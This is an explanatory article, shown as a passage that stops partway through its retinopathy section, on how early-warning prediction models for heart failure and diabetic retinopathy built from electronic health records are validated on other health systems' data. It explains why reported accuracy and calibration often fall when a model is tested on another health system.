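# External validation of health-record early-warning models for chronic disease, and why their reported accuracy often falls

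## What these models predict and how their accuracy is measured

Early-warning models for chronic disease are formulas or trained programs that estimate a patient's risk of a future or undetected illness. They use the electronic health record (EHR), a health service's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and visits. Because these records already exist, a health service can run a model over all its registered patients and offer further tests only to those at highest risk. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) reported that there were more than 300 such models for cardiovascular disease alone, but that very few prediction models of any kind had reached routine practice. One obstacle is that accuracy often falls when researchers test a model on the records of another health system.

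Heart failure and diabetic retinopathy are natural targets for early-warning models because both can go unnoticed for a long time. In heart failure, the heart no longer pumps or fills as it should, and in diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. *Scalable risk stratification of undiagnosed heart failure using routine health data* (Nakao, Nadarajah and colleagues, 2026) reports that heart failure affects nearly 60 million people and that about eight in ten cases are diagnosed only after a hospital admission. In 40% of the cases that hospitals diagnose, the patient had already gone to primary care with symptoms consistent with heart failure.

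### From record to risk score

In an invented example, a general practice runs a one-year heart failure model for a 72-year-old woman on 1 January 2026. Over the years, her doctors have entered diagnoses as codes from standard lists, the laboratory has sent in her blood results, and the prescribing software has logged each drug. Nobody recorded this data for prediction, so the model's developers have to turn a long, dated list into a few usable values. They choose how far back to look (the observation window), how far ahead to predict (the prediction window, here one year), and a rule for summarising each item. *Natural Language Processing of Unstructured Healthcare Data for Predicting Heart Failure* (2026), a study of people with type 2 diabetes, used three rules: whether an item had ever appeared, whether it had appeared in the past 12 months, and its most recent value in those 12 months.

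The table applies rules of this sort to the woman's record. The weights are made up.

| Entry in the record | Model input | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting value for everyone) | | −6.00 |
| Date of birth | Age 72: 0.07 for each year over 60 | +0.84 |
| Code for high blood pressure, 2011 | Ever recorded | +0.40 |
| Code for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), 2021 | Ever recorded | +1.00 |
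| Kidney filtration rate of 52, September 2025 | Latest value in 12 months is below 60 | +0.50 |
| Prescriptions for furosemide (a drug that drains excess fluid), from October 2025 | Any in 12 months | +1.10 |
| Sum | | −2.16 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. Converting her log-odds back to a risk gives 1/(1 + e^2.16) = 0.103, or about 10% over one year. If the model is right, about ten of every 100 people with her score will receive a heart failure diagnosis within the year. If a hospital pharmacy had supplied her furosemide and the practice had no record of it, her score would drop to 3.7%, even though the condition of her heart would be the same.

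Models differ widely in how much of the health record they use. *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records* (Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network built on data from Glasgow hospitals. Its inputs cover five years of diagnosis codes, drug classes, eight blood tests, blood pressure and body mass index. Blood pressure and body mass index were missing for 58% of patients. FIND-HF (Nakao and colleagues, 2026) uses only age, sex and six coded diagnoses, because routine records often lack measurements. It also leaves out obesity, which doctors tend to code only when they are treating it. FIND-HF therefore has no missing inputs for any patient, but only because it treats a disease as absent when there is no code for it.

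The outputs of the Glasgow model and FIND-HF also mean different things. The Glasgow model estimates the chance of a first heart failure admission three years ahead. Its developers matched each case with up to ten people of the same age and sex, so about 12% of their sample had the outcome. In the British records used for FIND-HF, about 1% of people received a heart failure diagnosis within a year. A predicted risk of 10% from the Glasgow model therefore applies to its matched sample, not to the general population.

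### Future, undiagnosed and known disease

Collins and colleagues distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate whether a disease is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. For chronic disease, it helps to divide prognostic models into two groups. Some predict whether people without a disease will develop it. For example, two older scores, ARIC-HF and PCP-HF, predict heart failure five to ten years ahead. Others predict the course of a disease that has already been diagnosed, such as death in heart failure or progression from mild to sight-threatening retinopathy.

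FIND-HF is technically a prognostic model, since it predicts a diagnosis of heart failure within the next year, but Nakao and colleagues intend it to find people who are already ill. The short window makes this plausible, because they cite evidence that more than two and a half years pass between the first symptoms in primary care and a diagnosis. They also used blood tests and ultrasound scans of the heart to check 224 people with no known heart failure, and found 31 new cases. About one in five of the people above the model's high-risk threshold had the disease. The people tested were at high risk of atrial fibrillation and had an average age above 70, so the yield could well be lower in the general population.

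### What each source of data contains

Developers and testers use three main kinds of data. One is the electronic health record (EHR) database, which holds what clinicians recorded during care. It can contain many test results and prescriptions, but a test appears only if somebody had a reason to order it. Nakao and colleagues built FIND-HF on one such database, CPRD Aurum, which links British general practice records to hospital admissions and deaths.

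An insurance-claims database holds the diagnosis codes, procedures, dispensed drugs and dates from providers' bills, usually with few or no clinical measurements. Claims cover huge numbers of people, but *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes them as less accurate than the medical record for identifying heart failure.

In a research cohort, investigators choose what to measure and follow a common schedule and protocol, and the participants have agreed to take part. The measurements are better than those in health records, but the participants are less typical. UK Biobank, for example, is a large British cohort that admitted only people aged 40 to 69. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that testing a model on this cohort leaves its accuracy in the wider population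 uncertain.

These differences determine whether a model can be used at all. ARIC-HF needs heart rate and past smoking, among other inputs. Nakao and colleagues could not apply it to anyone in JMDC, a Japanese claims database, because it has neither. Without filling in missing values, they could apply ARIC-HF to 1.7% of people in CPRD GOLD, a second British general practice database, and PCP-HF to 1.1%.

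The outcome also comes from the health record, so when a test compares predicted with "observed" heart failure, the observed cases are those with a diagnosis code. *Validity of Acute Cardiovascular Outcome Diagnoses Recorded in European Electronic Health Records* (2020), a systematic review, found that heart failure codes were usually correct but often missing. In 14 of 19 studies, at least 80% of the people with a code had the disease. Nine studies measured the share of true cases that had a code, and only one found it to be above 66%.

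### Ranking: AUROC and the C-statistic

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher predicted risks to people who get the disease than to people who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the C-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome. If every person who got the disease is paired with every person who did not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the person who got the disease had the higher predicted risk.

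An example with six invented patients shows how the AUROC is calculated. The 72-year-old woman, whose predicted risk was 10%, develops heart failure within the year, as does a man whose predicted risk was 4%. The other four, whose predicted risks were 6%, 3%, 2% and 1%, do not. Pairing each patient who develops heart failure with each who does not gives eight pairs. The patient who develops it has the higher predicted risk in every pair except the one that matches the man with the patient at 6%. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

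The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged. The woman's predicted risk would then be 0.1%, and no doctor would act on it, but the AUROC would still be 0.875.

Whether an AUROC is high depends on context. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, while 0.6 might be high where prediction is harder. The AUROC also depends on who is in the sample. A model that relies heavily on age will rank a mixed group of 40- to 90-year-olds far better than a group who are all 75. Nakao and colleagues decided in advance to call 0.70 to 0.80 "good" and anything higher "excellent". Such labels are common in the field and probably do some harm. Van Calster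 and colleagues hold that no AUROC value is enough to call a model useful.

### Calibration: whether the risks are right

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of people who get the disease. In the invented example below, a model has sorted 4,000 people in each of three health systems into four groups of 1,000 by predicted risk. The columns on the right show how many people in each group later developed heart failure.

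| Predicted risk | Expected cases | Observed, system A | Observed, system B | Observed, system C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 27 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 26 | 69 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 53 | 104 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 111 | 160 |
| All 4,000 | 360 | 360 | 195 | 360 |
| Calibration intercept | | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| AUROC (ties count half) | | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

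The intercept and slope come from fitting a line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the observed outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. Statisticians estimate the calibration intercept, a, with b fixed at 1, and its ideal value is 0. The predicted risks are too high overall if the intercept is negative and too low if it is positive. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, being too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people. A slope above 1 means they are too close together.

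In system A, the model's predicted risks are correct. In system B, the calibration intercept is −0.69, which means the true odds are half the predicted odds in every group (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). A patient with a predicted risk of 10% therefore has a true risk of about 5%, but the AUROC falls only from 0.74 to 0.73. In system C, the total number of cases matches the prediction, so the intercept is 0, but the lowest-risk group has nearly three times the expected number of cases and the highest-risk group has a fifth fewer than expected.

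Real models show both patterns. Riley and colleagues describe a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack in which observed deaths were 1.01 times the expected number, which looks excellent, but the slope was 0.72. Their second example, a model of breast cancer recurrence, had a slope of 1.10 and 27% more recurrences than predicted. Neither number can replace the other, and even together they can miss a problem in one part of the risk range, so statisticians also ask for a calibration plot, a curve of observed against predicted risk.

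A model can rank people well and still give seriously wrong risks, which the AUROC does not detect because it measures only ranking. The standard historical case concerns two British scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the American Framingham score that the guideline body NICE had adopted. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of both on two million patients. Framingham ranked people slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but its risks were too high. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have classed 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 as high risk, compared with 110 for QRISK2, whose risks were about right. The same problem has since appeared in heart failure. In 2026 Nakao and colleagues tested FIND-HF on Epic Cosmos, a pool of American records from hospitals that use the Epic record system.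 The AUROC was 0.784, almost the same as the 0.786 in the British development data, but the calibration intercept was −0.567, which the team interprets as risks too high on average.

How much such errors matter depends on the level of risk at which a doctor would act. Another measure, net benefit, accounts for this by subtracting false alarms, weighted according to that threshold, from true alarms.

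### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on people from the same source as its development data. Developers need this test because a model usually performs better on its development data than on new patients, partly through overfitting (fitting the chance quirks of a dataset). In cross-validation, developers divide the data into five or ten parts, build the model on all parts but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. In bootstrapping, they draw hundreds of random samples from the data, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They rebuild the model on each sample and measure how much better each rebuilt model performs on its sample than on the full data. They then subtract the average gap from the original model's result. Nakao and colleagues used 200 such samples.

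Internal validation cannot show the kind of error in system B. Within a single source, the average predicted risk matches the disease frequency almost automatically, as Van Calster and colleagues pointed out in 2019, so the error appears only when the model is used on data from another source.

The word "independent" can mislead in published papers. Drozdov and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 on an "independent testing set" of 8,977 patients. That set was drawn at random from the same Glasgow extract as the training data, so the result is an internal validation. Collins and colleagues call "independent" a misnomer for such splits.

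External validation tests an unchanged model on people from another place, health system or period. Riley and colleagues stress that refitting the model to the new data and then testing it is a different exercise. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of external validation in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*.

- A later period. Testers apply the model to newer patients in the setting where it began. EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, is a well-documented historical case. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its record in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start it predicted an average mortality of 5.6% against an actual 4.1%; by the end it predicted 7.6% against 2.8%. The C-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.
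- Another place. The model goes to a different hospital, region or country, as FIND-HF did when Nakao and colleagues took it from Britain to Japan.
- Another type of care. A model from hospital patients goes to general practice, or a model for adults goes to children. In an early example, a score for blood clots in the leg that came from hospital care missed more clots and raised more false alarms in primary care.

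A single test often combines these. Epic Cosmos differs from FIND-HF's development data in country, type of care and, largely, period (2021 to 2024, against 1998 to 2022). The aim of all such tests is to assess a model's transportability, meaning how far it keeps its accuracy in a population other than the one it was developed on. A test in a very similar population shows less about transportability and mostly shows whether the original result can be reproduced.

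### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) brings together the terms that statisticians and machine-learning researchers use for it. The paper uses X for the predictors and Y for the disease. Four kinds of shift matter most for health records, and the populations that Nakao and colleagues studied include real examples of three.

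- Patient mix, or P(X): the characteristics that affect risk have a different spread. People who stayed free of heart failure had an average age of 46 in the Japanese claims data and 69 in CPRD GOLD. Statisticians call this case mix.
- Disease frequency, or P(Y): a different share of people get the disease. Within a year, 0.7% of the Japanese group and 1.4% of the American group had a new heart failure code.
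- The link between predictors and disease, or P(Y|X): the same characteristics carry a different risk. Wan and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, where vaccination and new variants changed what a given set of symptoms meant for a patient's outlook.
- Measurement: the same fact enters the record differently. Among people without heart failure, fewer than 0.1% had a code for depression in the Japanese data, against 23% in the American. Illness alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide; coding habits probably account for much of it.

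These four kinds of change overlap. A change in measurement appears in the data only as a change in the predictors, in the disease frequency or in the link between the two. Wan and colleagues also drop the textbook assumption that only one thing shifts at a time. The example supports them, since the Japanese and American groups differ in age, disease frequency and coding at once. A lower AUROC or a non-zero intercept in a new population is a sign that something has shifted, but it does not identify what.

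## Heart failure models tested on other health systems' records

*Predicting incident heart failure from population-based nationwide electronic health records* (Nakao, Nadarajah and colleagues, 2024) set out the plan for FIND-HF at a time when researchers had seldom tested heart failure models on another health system's records. The results followed in July 2026 and cover almost 19 million people in Britain, Japan, the United States and Taiwan. The team built the model on 3.5 million people aged 40 or over in CPRD Aurum, none of whom had a heart failure code at the start. Of the five kinds of model they tried, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, was best at ranking people by risk, with an AUROC of 0.794. They chose logistic regression, which adds up weights and converts the sum into a risk, because it did almost as well (0.786) and existing record software can run it.

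They then applied the unchanged formula to four other databases.

| Records | People | New cases within a year | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPRD Aurum, Britain (development) | 3,520,186 | 37,094 (1.05%) | 0.786 | 1.029 | 0 |
| CPRD GOLD, Britain | 570,850 | 5,954 (1.04%) | 0.722 | 0.902 | −0.634 |
| JMDC claims, Japan | 6,820,694 | 48,075 (0.70%) | 0.728 | 1.149 | 1.691 |
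| Epic Cosmos, United States | 7,710,398 | 109,473 (1.42%) | 0.784 | 0.861 | −0.567 |
| National Taiwan University Hospital (admissions only) | 171,341 | 823 (0.48%) | 0.85 | – | – |

The percentages here come from the paper's counts because two of the printed percentages do not match them. The text gives the yearly frequency of the outcome as 0.1% in Aurum and 1.6% in Taiwan. By the counts, it was 1.05% and 0.48%, so the outcome was less than half as common in the Taiwanese data.

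### Ranking fell most within Britain

The AUROC fell by 0.064 between the two British databases but by only 0.002 between Britain and the United States. Chance explains very little of this because the samples are so large. The 95% confidence interval in GOLD runs from 0.715 to 0.728.

The two British databases cover different practices and use different diagnosis codes. According to the 2024 protocol, GOLD covers practices that use Vision software and record diagnoses in Read codes, and only 30% of those practices are in England. Aurum covers English practices that use EMIS Web software and SNOMED CT codes. GOLD excludes practices that later joined Aurum, so none is counted twice.

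The people in the datasets also differ, and that probably matters more for ranking. FIND-HF relies most on age, vascular disease (angina, heart attack, stroke and narrowed arteries in the limbs) and atrial fibrillation. In Aurum, people later diagnosed with heart failure were on average 12.6 years older than those who were not, compared with 6.3 years in GOLD, 7.5 in Japan and 9.5 in the United States. The smaller this gap, the less age helps the model tell the two groups apart. The American cases also stood out for atrial fibrillation, with 23.5% having a code for it, against 5.0% of other people. In GOLD, the figures were 9.9% and 2.3%.

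People without heart failure averaged 69.0 years in the GOLD sample and 61.5 in Aurum. The reason is unclear, since both databases are supposed to be broadly representative of the British population and both samples start at age 40. In the protocol, the team planned to develop the model in GOLD and test it in Aurum, the reverse of what they later did, and to match each heart failure case with up to five people of similar age and the same sex. The 2026 paper says that the methods changed as more datasets became available. If some of the matching survived in the GOLD extract, it would have narrowed the age gap between people with and without heart failure and lowered the AUROC, even if the model works well in ordinary British practices. That is only a guess, but it is a reason not to read 0.722 as FIND-HF's accuracy in the rest of Britain.

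### How far out the predicted risks were

The age difference also helps explain why FIND-HF's predictions were too high in GOLD. New diagnoses were as common there as in Aurum, although the people in GOLD were over seven years older. A model that adds risk for every year of age will predict a higher rate in the older group.

Nakao and colleagues interpreted the three intercepts as showing that predicted risks were too high on average in GOLD and Epic Cosmos and too low in Japan. The size of the errors depends on how the team calculated the intercepts. If they held the slope at 1, as statisticians usually do, the true odds were 0.53 times the predicted odds in GOLD, 0.57 times in Epic Cosmos and 5.4 times in Japan. But the paper does not state that they did. For the older scores in GOLD, its results table marks the intercept as fixed at 0 while the slope varies, which suggests that the team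 fitted the intercept and slope together for FIND-HF. An intercept fitted that way gives the error for someone with a predicted risk of 50%, and hardly anyone in these databases can have had a risk near that. For everyone else, the error also depends on the slope.

The table below shows both versions calculated for a person with a predicted risk of 1.49%, the team's threshold for high risk.

| Records | Predicted risk | True risk if the slope was held at 1 | True risk if intercept and slope came from one fit |
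|---|---|---|---|
| CPRD GOLD | 1.49% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| JMDC | 1.49% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Epic Cosmos | 1.49% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

With either version, the predictions were too high in GOLD and much too low in Japan. The American result is less certain. With a joint fit, predicted risks in Epic Cosmos were slightly too low below about 1.7%, too high above it, and close to correct at the threshold.

The joint fit seems more likely. If the true odds in Japan had been 5.4 times the predicted odds throughout, FIND-HF's average prediction there would have been about 0.13%, an eighth of the rate in Aurum. The Japanese group was 15 years younger and had fewer diagnoses, so its average should be lower, but an eighth seems too low. The ratio of observed to expected cases would settle the question and was planned in the protocol, but the main results give intercepts and slopes instead.

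Even the milder underestimate would affect who gets tested. If a Japanese insurer offered heart scans to everyone with a predicted risk above 1.49%, its cutoff would correspond to a true risk of about 4%, and it would miss many people whom a British practice using the same rule would test.

### An easier outcome in Taiwan

The highest AUROC in the study, 0.85, came from Taiwan, but the task there was different. The team counted only hospital admissions with heart failure as the main diagnosis, among people who already attended a large university hospital. People ill enough to be admitted tend to have more on record beforehand. Of the 823 patients admitted, 44% already had a code for atrial fibrillation, compared with 12.5% of the cases in Aurum. The result suggests that FIND-HF is good at identifying severe heart failure, but not that it would find undiagnosed disease better in Taiwan than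 in Britain.

In one test that did not depend on codes, the team examined the small British group with blood tests and heart scans, and the AUROC was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.69 to 0.85). Nobody in that group was known to have atrial fibrillation at the outset, so one of the model's main inputs was almost useless. However, the team chose the 1.49% threshold because it worked best in these same people, which is another reason to expect a lower yield elsewhere.

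### Older scores and the inputs they need

The PCP-HF score, which predates FIND-HF, seemed to work well in another health system. American researchers built it on population cohorts, and in 2022 *Validation of Heart Failure-Specific Risk Equations in 1.3 Million Israeli Adults* reported its performance in the records of a large Israeli health organisation. Among 1,394,411 people with an average age of just under 50, the C-statistic was 0.82 for heart failure within five years and 0.84 within ten. The paper's abstract concludes that the equations predict risk accurately, but it only gives figures for how well they rank people by risk.

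The 2026 results were much worse. In the Japanese claims data, Nakao and colleagues found that PCP-HF had an AUROC of 0.702 and a calibration slope of 0.432, so its predictions were far too spread out. In GOLD, the AUROC was 0.598 for PCP-HF and 0.599 for ARIC-HF, which had a slope of 0.596. FIND-HF outperformed both scores in every comparison the team made, in both men and women.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the team scored the two older models, which predict risk over five to ten years, on diagnoses within one year. The team also did not fill in missing measurements such as blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol, so they could calculate PCP-HF for 26.7% of the Japanese group but for only about 6,300 people in GOLD, and ARIC-HF for about 9,700. General practitioners are more likely to measure blood pressure and cholesterol in patients they are worried about, so people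 with complete inputs were probably more alike in risk than the whole population, and harder to rank. These groups are also small for a disease that develops in about one person in a hundred each year, and the confidence interval for PCP-HF in GOLD is wide, from 0.544 to 0.652. FIND-HF's score of 0.722 is based on all 570,850 people.

PCP-HF may therefore be a better score than its British result suggests. But its coverage is the more serious problem for a practice that wants to screen its whole list. A score that can be calculated for only one patient in ninety cannot serve as an early-warning system, however well it ranks those patients. The team lacked the resources to run either score on Epic Cosmos, the database where FIND-HF's ranking held up best, so no comparison is available there.

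### Patients who already have artery disease

In *Prediction of incident heart failure in established atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease*, Reitsma, Lim and colleagues (2026) built SMART2-HF for a narrower group, people whose arterial disease has already led to a problem such as a heart attack, a stroke or an aneurysm of the main abdominal artery, but who do not have heart failure. It estimates their risk of a first hospital admission with heart failure, or death from it, over ten years or a lifetime. The model was developed on a research cohort at one Dutch hospital, with 7,698 patients and 1,031 cases, and its internal C-statistic was 0.748.

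The external tests used 240,741 patients, including 24,885 cases, from six sources: British general practice records, a Swedish heart registry, a Norwegian population study, a Polish cohort, the Estonian Biobank and an international registry called REACH. The pooled C-statistic was 0.696 (confidence interval 0.674 to 0.717), a fall of about 0.05. This was somewhat smaller than FIND-HF's fall between the two British databases.

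The team tested whether the small development sample could explain this drop. They built a second version of the model on the Swedish registry, which has almost ten times as many patients, and tried both versions on the Norwegian and Polish data. The Swedish version ranked women about as well as the original did, and men worse. This makes sample size alone an unlikely explanation, though it does not entirely rule out the development data as a cause, because the Swedish patients had all had heart attacks and were less varied than the Dutch ones.

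Missing inputs may have contributed. SMART2-HF uses the inputs of an existing score for heart attack and stroke and adds body mass index and atrial fibrillation specifically for heart failure. The British extract had no atrial fibrillation data for its 110,309 patients, who made up nearly half of the people in the external tests. The Polish and REACH data lacked C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, and the Estonian data lacked the cholesterol measure. Age may also have contributed, because the team built the model on patients aged 40 to 90 but tested it only on those up to 80.

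Reitsma and colleagues state in their abstract that predicted risks matched observed incidence in external validation, but they had first adjusted the model. They divided Europe into regions by the death rate from cardiovascular disease, and in each region multiplied the underlying rate of heart failure by a constant so that expected and observed cases agreed. This simple form of updating does not change how people are ranked by risk within a region. The constants came from British data for low-risk countries, Swedish data for moderate-risk countries and Polish data for high-risk ones. The team then drew calibration plots for the same three sources, so average predicted risk was bound to be about right, much as it is in internal validation.

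Only the Norwegian and Estonian data really tested the constants. Norway shares a constant with Britain, although the rate of heart failure was 13.3 per 1,000 person-years in the Norwegian patients and 18.9 in the British. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.) Estonia's constant comes from 1,456 Polish patients. The team judged calibration adequate in both countries, which is encouraging but does not show how well the original Dutch model would have performed without adjustment. The team had no suitable data for the countries at very high risk, so it reused the Polish constant.

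### Models of death and deterioration

Published accuracy can be harder to compare for models of patients who already have heart failure, because the predicted outcome sometimes changes between tests.

MARKER-HF estimates the risk of death from eight routine measurements: diastolic blood pressure and seven blood tests. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Guiding the Management of Heart Failure Patients*, a systematic review, reports that the model's early results were an AUROC of 0.88 in internal validation and of 0.84 and 0.81 in two outside groups of patients. According to the review, the developers had trained the model to separate patients who died within 90 days from patients whose last known follow-up came 800 days or more after the first hospital stay. That excludes everyone in between, such as a patient who died after six months or one whose follow-up ended after a year. The risk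 for these patients is the hardest to judge, so leaving them out makes almost any model look more accurate.

A later test included them. Ahmad, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Risk Models to Predict Mortality Risk*, used MARKER-HF to predict who would die within one year among 6,764 patients of Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago-based group of ten hospitals and more than 100 other sites. The AUROC was 0.70, down from 0.88. The prediction task had also become harder, so the drop should not be attributed entirely to the change of hospital.

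Two older formulas, the Seattle Heart Failure Model and MAGGIC, each scored 0.71 in the same patients, but they were at a disadvantage because of missing data. Both use a doctor's grading of the patient's symptoms, which Northwestern recorded only as free text in a few notes, so Ahmad and colleagues gave every patient the same middling grade. For MAGGIC, they also had to assume that every patient had been diagnosed within the past 18 months. MARKER-HF's advantage was convenience. With at most one missing value filled in, it could be used for 81% of the 9,231 eligible patients, while the other two needed three or four filled in to reach a similar number.

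All three formulas were well calibrated, except that they overestimated risk in the highest-risk patients. But the team excluded patients who had no recorded death and no visit after the first year. This removed some survivors but no known deaths, which raised the observed death rate to 19%. In a health system that could trace everyone, the same predictions might look too high.

Heart failure models are still seldom built from health records. Occhino (2026) reviewed 58 models of death or hospital admission in heart failure and found that 79% used clinical data, while the rest used health records or a mixture of sources. The review also found that 86% of the models had undergone "internal and/or external validation". This category combines the two types of validation, so it doesn't show how many models were tested on patients from another health system.

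One of the larger recent attempts used deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns patterns directly from the raw record. The developers trained the model on 52,265 heart failure inpatients at a single centre, where it predicted severe deterioration within a year with a C-statistic of 0.91. In 2025, *Predicting Near-term Mortality in Heart Failure* reported a C-statistic of 0.79 in an external test on 75,086 patients and 380,441 admissions.

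A fall of 0.12 is the largest here between two tests with broadly the same purpose, but more than the health system changed. The original outcome was death or referral for a transplant or a mechanical heart pump. The new data did not readily show referrals, so the developers counted deaths alone. The new patients were also synthetic. The data came from a competition that supplied artificial records in place of those of real American veterans, and artificial records may lose some of the links between inputs and outcome that a model depends on. Finally, the developers may have retrained the network on the new data. In the abstract, they describe testing the model's "architecture" and its adaptability "with retraining". If they did retrain it, 0.79 is the accuracy of a new model with the same design, and the test was not an external validation in the usual sense. The study shows that the design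 can produce useful rankings from a different record system, but not how far the original model's accuracy would fall among real patients elsewhere.

### A test with 29 events

Most hospitals that want to check a model have far fewer patients than this. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, van Maarschalkerwaart, Wierda and colleagues (2026) studied people who came to a day clinic for diuretics by drip because tablets no longer controlled their fluid. They wanted to predict who would be admitted to hospital for heart failure within 30 days. Their model uses age, kidney function, sodium, haemoglobin and NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. They built it on 366 patients at one Dutch hospital, 88 of whom were admitted, and tested it on 127 patients at another, 29 of whom were admitted. Both hospitals used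 the same treatment scheme and rules for whom to treat, and their admission rates were nearly equal, at 24.0% and 22.8%.

The AUROC fell from 0.73 at the hospital where the model was developed to 0.65 at the second hospital. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives approximate ones from the numbers of patients and events. The interval at the second hospital is 0.53 to 0.77, so the model could be barely better than guessing there, or better than it appeared at the first hospital. By the same method, the interval for the difference between the hospitals runs from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.06.

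The calibration results are no more certain. At the second hospital, the slope was 0.81 and the intercept was −0.53, which van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues take as a sign that predicted risks were too high. As with FIND-HF, the intercept needs careful interpretation, because its meaning depends on whether the slope was held at 1 or estimated with it. After shrinking the model's weights to allow for overfitting, the team reset its average risk to fit the first hospital, so an intercept with the slope held at 1 would be 0 there. They report 0.09, which implies that they estimated the intercept and slope together. If so, a predicted risk of 24% at the second hospital corresponded to a true risk of about 19%. But 29 admissions among 127 patients are compatible with an underlying admission rate anywhere from 16% to 31%, so the overestimate could be substantial or due to chance.

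The team calls this test exploratory and asks for further validation, which seems right. If the model ranked patients equally well and the admission rate stayed the same, they would need about 725 patients, with about 165 admissions, to narrow the interval around the AUROC to 0.05 on either side. That is nearly six times as many patients as the second hospital treated in four and a half years.

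## Diabetic retinopathy models tested on other health systems' records

Diabetic retinopathy, unlike heart failure, leaves damage that a trained grader can see in a photograph of the eye. In the mild stage, small blood vessels in the retina bulge and leak. Later, some vessels close and the retina grows fragile new ones that bleed easily (proliferative retinopathy). Swelling can also damage the macula, the centre of the retina, which people need for reading. Because the disease can go unnoticed for a long time, guidelines recommend an eye examination every year or two for people with diabetes.

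Many people miss these examinations. *Detecting diabetic retinopathy through machine learning on electronic health record data* (Ogunyemi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients examined in Los Angeles County's public health service rose from 37.7% in 2012 to 64% in 2019, after clinics began taking retinal photographs themselves. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm for Predicting Diabetes Retinopathy* (Rhee, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which only 46% of South Koreans with diabetes had had their retinas checked. A clinic could use a risk score calculated from the health record to decide which unexamined patients to call first.

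A score could also help after screening. In Britain, patients with more serious signs go on to hospital eye clinics, but *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* (Haider, Adderley and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50% to 78% of them do not need treatment yet. The clinics are overloaded, and delays harm the patients whose disease is progressing fastest.

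### Predicting a first diagnosis

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2021) built the model in *Derivation and Validation of Essential Predictors and Risk Index for Early Detection* on Cerner Health Facts, which pools records from more than 200 American hospitals. The model uses two years of data to predict a first retinopathy code six months later. The team kept ten of 26 candidate inputs, including age, years since the diabetes diagnosis, kidney and nerve complications, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. They used XGBoost for the main model and turned the ten inputs into a simple points index. Of the 97,876 patients with diabetes, 3.8% had a retinopathy code.

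The team then tested both versions on 7,317 patients from the University of Kansas Medical Center and its affiliates, which use Epic software. The model's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the index's from 0.81 to 0.73. Since both fell by 0.08, XGBoost's complexity probably did not cause the drop. One of the ten inputs, the white blood cell count, had no clear link with retinopathy in Kansas, possibly because the sample was smaller.

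Wang and colleagues conclude that their results imply generalizability to all patients with diabetes, but one other medical centre is limited evidence for that. They also measured only how well the model ranks patients by risk. In Kansas, 11.9% of patients had a retinopathy code, three times the share in the Cerner data, so risks calculated from the Cerner data could be much too low there. In both datasets, patients who had not had an eye exam counted as free of the disease, so the difference may partly reflect how often patients had their eyes checked.

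A more practical problem is that the study included only people with results for all 20 blood tests. People who skip eye examinations may well skip blood tests too, so the model's accuracy is least certain for the patients it is meant to find.

Rhee's study, four years later, found a larger fall. The development data came from 14,694 people with type 2 diabetes at Kyung Hee University Medical Center in Seoul, of whom 348 (2.4%) received a retinopathy code within three years. The test data came from 1,856 patients at two other hospitals, one of which belongs to the same university, and 137 of them (7.4%) received a code. XGBoost did best of the five kinds of model, but its AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.717. With 137 cases, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.77 for the lower figure, so chance cannot explain the fall. The AUROCs of the other four models fell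 by between 0.11 and 0.15.

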